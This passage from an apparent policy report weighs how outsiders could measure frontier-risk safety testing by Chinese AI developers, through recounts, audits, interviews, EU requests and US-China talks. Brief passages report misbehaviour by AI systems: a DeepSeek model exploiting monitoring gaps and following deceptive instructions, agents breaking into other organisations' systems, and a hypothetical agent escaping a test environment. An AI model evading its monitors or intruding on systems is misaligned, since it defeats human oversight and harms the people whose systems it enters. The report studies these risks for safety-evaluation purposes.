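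Distillation from an American model is a poor explanation for Chinese models' refusals on Chinese politics. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, while the American models refused only 23%. Outsiders can therefore be more confident that Chinese developers worked on political refusals than that they worked on the weapons refusals their models also show.

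### How the models have changed

Comparing versions of a model can reveal safety work that a single score can't. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a risk index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which found that models released over the previous year had reached record risk levels in all four areas. The highest index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

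The risk indices for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose sharply and then fell, while those for GPT and Claude stayed low throughout. The Chinese companies were hardly making their models less capable over that period, so the fall suggests that their safeguards improved. They had published very little about this work, which makes the fall some of the better evidence that comparisons miss work on frontier risk. The pattern also suggests that the companies released the riskier versions before doing enough of that work.

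In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were still improving but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. By August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that rise may come from changes to the platform, and a more capable model can be riskier even with the same safeguards. The trends also cover American models, so they don't show that Chinese developers in particular had neglected loss of control.

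Later tests of DeepSeek fit the same pattern. AsiaOne reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model, despite stronger safety controls, could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Companies can use the same methods to train models to refuse both political questions and questions about pathogens, but this training does much less to stop an agent from evading its monitors during a legitimate task.

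## What evidence would settle the question

Nobody has yet collected the evidence that would best show which of the three views is right. Most of it would cost very little to collect compared with training a model, but much of it depends on companies or officials cooperating. Here is what someone who holds each view should expect to find.

| Evidence | If the comparisons miss a lot of frontier work | If the low marks are about right | If the hidden work mostly concerns content |
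|---|---|---|---|
| A bilingual recount of published disclosures | Many overlooked tests for weapons, hacking or loss of control | Few overlooked tests of any kind | Many overlooked tests, nearly all on content |
| Security assessments from the filings | Frontier tests that the standards don't require | The minimum needed to pass | Careful content tests and little else |
| Confidential interviews | Several people independently describe unpublished frontier tests | People describe little testing, or tests after launch | People describe months of work on political answers |
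| Dated internal records | Frontier results from before release, some of which changed a decision | Gaps, or records that begin after public criticism | Full records on content and thin ones on frontier risk |
| Staff and computing | Frontier teams of a similar relative size to American ones | Small teams and small budgets | Large teams made up mostly of moderators and compliance staff |

The views in the last two columns differ mainly in how much content work they imply. A study that counted only frontier tests could therefore show that the comparisons had missed something important, but it couldn't distinguish between those two views.

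Before anyone checks, each side should also commit to a prediction of how many of the five main developers other than Tencent and Z.ai had tested a flagship model for frontier risks before release. Someone who believes in a large undercount might predict four or five, while a sceptic might predict none or one.

### Counting the public disclosures again

The Future of Life Institute or SemiAnalysis could start recounting Chinese developers' disclosed safety tests now, without anyone's permission. A bilingual team would search company websites, WeChat accounts, model pages, service agreements and the CAICT site that holds the July 2025 disclosures. It would record each statement that a named company had run a particular kind of test on a particular model. Two coders would classify each statement separately, without seeing the company's name, and report how often they agreed. The team should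 count American developers' disclosures in the same way.

The main obstacles are that the work is tedious and pages disappear. DeepSeek removed its risk policy a day after posting it, so the team would have to save a copy of everything it found. A company that knew about the recount could publish many vague statements or backdate new pages. The coders can deal with most of this by counting only statements that name a model, a test and a result, and by checking dates against archived copies.

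The team could also estimate how much it had missed. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch and tag some, release them, catch a second batch and see how many have tags. The method is called capture-recapture, and here two separate searches take the place of the two catches. If an English search finds *n*₁ disclosures, a Chinese search finds *n*₂, and *m* of them turn up in both, then:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

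In a hypothetical example, the English search finds 40 disclosures, the Chinese search finds 60, and 24 appear in both. The English search finds 24 of the Chinese search's 60, or 40%. If it also finds 40% of all disclosures, there are about 100 in total. Together the two searches find 76 different disclosures, so they miss about 24.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance might throw off the estimate, is roughly:

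√(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × (*n*₁ − *m*) × (*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ *m*³)

This comes to 10, so the total is probably between about 80 and 120. But the formula assumes that finding a disclosure in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. The true total is 100 in every row.

| Relationship between the searches | English | Chinese | Both | Estimated total |
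|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 60 | 24 | 100 |
| Both teams follow the same leads | 40 | 60 | 32 | 75 |
| The English team can't find Chinese-only disclosures | 30 | 50 | 10 | 150 |

In the middle row, both teams might start from the same newsletter. They would then find more of the same disclosures, which would lower their estimate of how many they had missed to seven, when the true number was 32. Differences in prominence also lower the estimate, because both teams are likely to find an 81-page system card and to miss a paragraph in an annex.

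The bottom row assumes that 60 disclosures are available in English and 40 only in Chinese. The English team finds half of the 60. The Chinese team finds 20 of the 60 and 30 of the other 40. Both teams find only ten of the same disclosures, so the estimate is 50% too high. An overestimate is the more likely mistake in a study of language barriers. A better study would use two bilingual teams with different starting points and make a separate estimate for each language.

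For frontier risk, the numbers are also so small that one document could change whether the undercount looked large or trivial. If the searches found four and six frontier tests, with two in common, the estimate would be 12 tests in total. With one in common it would be 24, and with three it would be eight.

The method also cannot count documents that only a regulator has. A confidential filing cannot appear in either search, so it does not change any of the three numbers. If the CAC held 500 more test results, the estimate would still be 100.

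### Opening the filings

The CAC could publish statistics without naming any company. The useful ones would be how many filings included any test for weapons, hacking or loss of control, how many questions covered each, how often models refused them, and how often officials sent an application back. A company could also release its own assessment with the questions and keywords blacked out. There are some good reasons for this, since published questions are easy to train for.

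Reading the seven main developers' flagship filings in full would be much more informative than averaging across all 868 filings or sampling them at random, and much less work. Averages would be of limited use because most of the services are not frontier models. If each of the seven developers has one flagship filing, an inspector who read 60 filings at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the seven.

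The CAC has little reason to agree to release detailed figures. They would show how often models break political rules, and weak results could embarrass the regulator as well as the companies. Even if it did, outsiders couldn't check its totals. A company could also add five easy questions about pathogens to its next filing and announce that officials had reviewed its model's biological safety. A released assessment should therefore give the number of questions on each topic, the date, the exact version of the model and whether its filters were on.

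#### A precedent from medicine

Drug regulation is a good example of what researchers can learn from opened files. Before American regulators approve a drug, its maker must give them the results of all the relevant trials, including those it never publishes. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues used the Food and Drug Administration's reviews to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants.

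| | Regulator's files | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials with an apparently positive result | 38 | 48 |
| Share positive | 51% | 94% |

Companies had left 23 trials unpublished, and journal articles had presented 11 others as positive although the regulator didn't consider them so. Readers of the journals had therefore undercounted the trials, and the published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full files did.

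The same could happen with AI. If a filing contained 3,000 tests the public didn't know about, the company would deserve credit for running them, but the results might make its model look worse. But the drug files contained the trials outsiders cared about because the regulator required them, whereas China's filing standards require no tests for frontier risk.

### Interviews with people who have seen the work

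Academics or journalists could interview safety staff and the lawyers and consultants who prepare filings, as Bit Wise did in 2024. Consultants are particularly useful because one consultant may have handled dozens of filings for different companies. Interviewers should ask narrow questions with short answers, such as "Did the last question bank you saw contain anything about pathogens?", rather than broad questions that invite long, general answers, such as "Does the company take safety seriously?"

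A foreign researcher asking about confidential submissions to the CAC could put people in danger. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and China expanded its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data. That year the police also raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid interviews with industry experts.

One way to protect respondents is to have each person toss a coin in private, then answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin. If 60 of 100 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin, which leaves about ten honest yeses among the other 50, or 20%. The coin makes this estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. There may not even be 100 suitable people to ask, so conventional interviews with a few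 trusted contacts would probably be more informative.

Interviewees can also exaggerate. An engineer may be proud of a small test, a consultant has filing services to sell, and a company might coach anyone it allows to talk. Accounts of the same test from two people who don't know about each other's interviews would be much more convincing than one account, as long as the researcher counts it as one test.

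### Dated records shown to an auditor

An auditor could read a company's internal test records and publish only a few answers, such as whether it tested a model for biological misuse, when, and whether the result affected the release. This would come closest to revealing the virologists' test that the company recorded in an internal memo. It would also cover models used only inside the company, which need no filing.

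Which company is audited matters. Five of the seven developers haven't disclosed whether they tested before release, so the share that has could be anything from 29% to 100%. Auditing one of those five would raise the minimum to 43% if it found a serious frontier test, or lower the maximum to 86% if it found none. Auditing Z.ai would be a worthwhile check on its survey answers, but would change the range only if it showed those answers were false.

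Companies could mislead an auditor by writing records later or showing only the good ones. The auditor should therefore choose the models and look for traces outside the safety team's control, such as a virologist's invoice or a computing cluster's logs. A company could also register a hash of each record when it creates it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. This would prove that the record existed by that date and hadn't changed since, but not that it was true or that there were no others.

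Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model without seeing the company's files, and politics makes those files harder to get. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, relays a report that China's regulator is looking into whether data from DeepSeek and Moonshot reached Anthropic. Neither company is likely to share internal files with a foreign auditor during that investigation.

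Chinese developers also have reason to fear how American politicians would use the records. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing, and warned that the models' behaviour may differ in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. This warning is a reasonable argument for closer inspection, but a company might expect every weakness it revealed to appear in the next report.

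Financial auditing offers some encouragement, because Chinese authorities have accepted foreign inspection of sensitive files there. For years, China stopped American inspectors from examining how accounting firms audited Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 the two governments agreed to inspections in Hong Kong. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. But China agreed to the inspections under heavy financial pressure, and no AI developer faces comparable pressure over its safety records.

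### Counting staff and computing

Companies could report how many people work on safety and how much computing power they use for tests. For Z.ai and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong, an accountant could check the figures alongside the annual accounts. Outsiders could make a rough estimate from job advertisements.

Counts of safety staff are easy to produce and easy to manipulate. A company could reclassify 200 content moderators as safety staff without lying or doing any more testing. The figures would have to count people who work on weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks separately from everyone else.

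Spending on computing can also mislead, because some of the most useful tests cost very little. Suppose that running a model costs $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A test of 1,000 written questions, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost $2. A test in which an AI agent tries 100 hacking tasks ten times each, at 5 million tokens per attempt, would cost $5,000. These prices are invented, but the difference is realistic. A tiny computing budget would cast doubt on a company's claim to have tested agents thoroughly, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether virologists had written a hundred test questions for the company.

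### What the European Union can demand

The European Union already has a power close to what outsiders need. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

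Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. A recall is a weaker threat when people have already downloaded the model's weights.

The EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer AI in Europe, as Yicai reported in Chinese in August. A company can put a model on the European market just by offering it for download, so the Act may cover open-weight releases that seem to need no filing in China.

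Open-source models are a large exception, because they don't need the technical documentation unless they pose a systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the threshold. Newer models may well exceed the threshold, but efficient training could keep a very capable model below it.

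The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. There were two sets of questions, one on safety and one on copyright and transparency.

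With so many recipients, it would be surprising if no Chinese developer had received one, but none has been publicly confirmed. Officials have linked only American companies to specific safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office had already judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, so it does sometimes question a company's own account.

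*DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor* (Barbu, 2026) describes requests to the three Chinese companies about AI that can improve itself. The article concerns Ro Khanna, an American congressman who wants a treaty with China that would allow inspections of AI laboratories. The requests therefore seem to be part of his campaign, in which case the companies can probably ignore them, but they could easily be confused with demands under the AI Act.

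Even if a Chinese developer replied in full to the EU's AI Office, the reply might stay confidential, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Chinese and EU officials would then both hold the record, but the public still couldn't read it. China's Data Security Law could also block the reply, since it forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without approval. It isn't clear whether the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body.

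The AI Office could still tell the public how many Chinese providers had replied, and how many had tested for each frontier risk before release, without publishing anyone's documents. Its new whistleblower tool also gives employees a safer option than contacting a journalist, although employees in China might not see it as safer. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, roughly one for each company that received a request, so it is unlikely to examine many replies in depth.

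### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results from approved laboratories in another. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development have accepted one another's chemical safety data for decades if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections, so a company doesn't have to repeat the same toxicity test in every country.

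In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, suggested exploring something similar for AI, according to AI Safety in China. No government appears to have agreed to it by December. Concordia AI was one of 20 organisations the European AI Office chose for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Its participation is a useful start, but it doesn't accredit Concordia or commit Europe to accepting its results.

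A working system would need shared methods and a way to check the laboratories. A government could cheat most easily by approving a lenient laboratory to help its own companies. To guard against this, a Chinese and a European laboratory could test the same model separately and compare scores before anyone relied on either laboratory's results. CAICT would also have to start naming the models it tests.

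Mutual recognition of test results would reveal a lot about future models but very little about whether companies had tested earlier ones. But it might weaken the excuse that publishing brings no benefit, because a Chinese developer could use one good result to satisfy customers and regulators in several places.

### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but didn't formally discuss its risks again for two years. In May 2026, the two presidents agreed to restart talks. Officials held a first session during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the leaders announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due in November.

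Neither the US-China AI dialogue nor the incident channel obliges a developer to show anyone its tests. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. By 17 November the governments had announced no separate date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models, but China's public summary didn't mention them. There is no public sign that Chinese developers have taken part or submitted records.

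Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement has no bearing on company testing. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Some Chinese experts want technical exchanges. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports sharing evaluation and red-teaming methods if both sides do it. Cai adds that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". So a request for Chinese filings alone would probably fail, but an exchange of the same five statistics from each country might have a chance.

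Institutions are a problem even when leaders agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly argues that the officials who know how to test models are not the ones with authority. CAISI has the most expertise in the US government but can't require anything of companies. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations, although its joint findings on Kimi K3 came out in July. China doesn't have an evaluator of frontier models with clear authority either.

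The incident channel might produce some evidence by accident. A Chinese company can't warn anyone that its agent has escaped a test environment unless it was monitoring the agent, so an alert would be a sign of real safety practice as well as of a failure. But the governments would probably keep the alert secret, and a company could avoid awkward questions by not looking for incidents.

### Which evidence to seek first

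The options below are ranked only by what the public would learn from each about frontier testing by Chinese developers, and by how likely anyone is to carry it out.

| Rank | Option | How much it would tell | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An audit of dated internal records | Most, including tests nobody reported | Medium for one willing company, low for all seven |
| 2 | A bilingual recount | A good deal about published work, nothing about confidential work | High |
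| 3 | Interviews with staff and consultants | A fair amount, if accounts agree | Medium, with risks to those who talk |
| 4 | Redacted flagship filings | A lot about what officials see | Low, unless a company volunteers |
| 5 | EU document requests | A lot to officials, perhaps little to the public | Medium |
| 6 | Aggregate CAC statistics | Some, if broken down by type of developer | Low |
| 7 | Counts of staff and computing | Little without strict definitions | Medium |
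| 8 | Mutual recognition of tests | Little about past work | Low for now |
| 9 | The US-China dialogue | Little, unless its scope changes | Low |

The recount should be done first, because it would take little work and give an auditor a list of claims to check. The most useful audit after that would be of Alibaba or another large developer that has published little about frontier risk. The auditor could begin with the developer's current flagship model and ask for every test result dated before its release.
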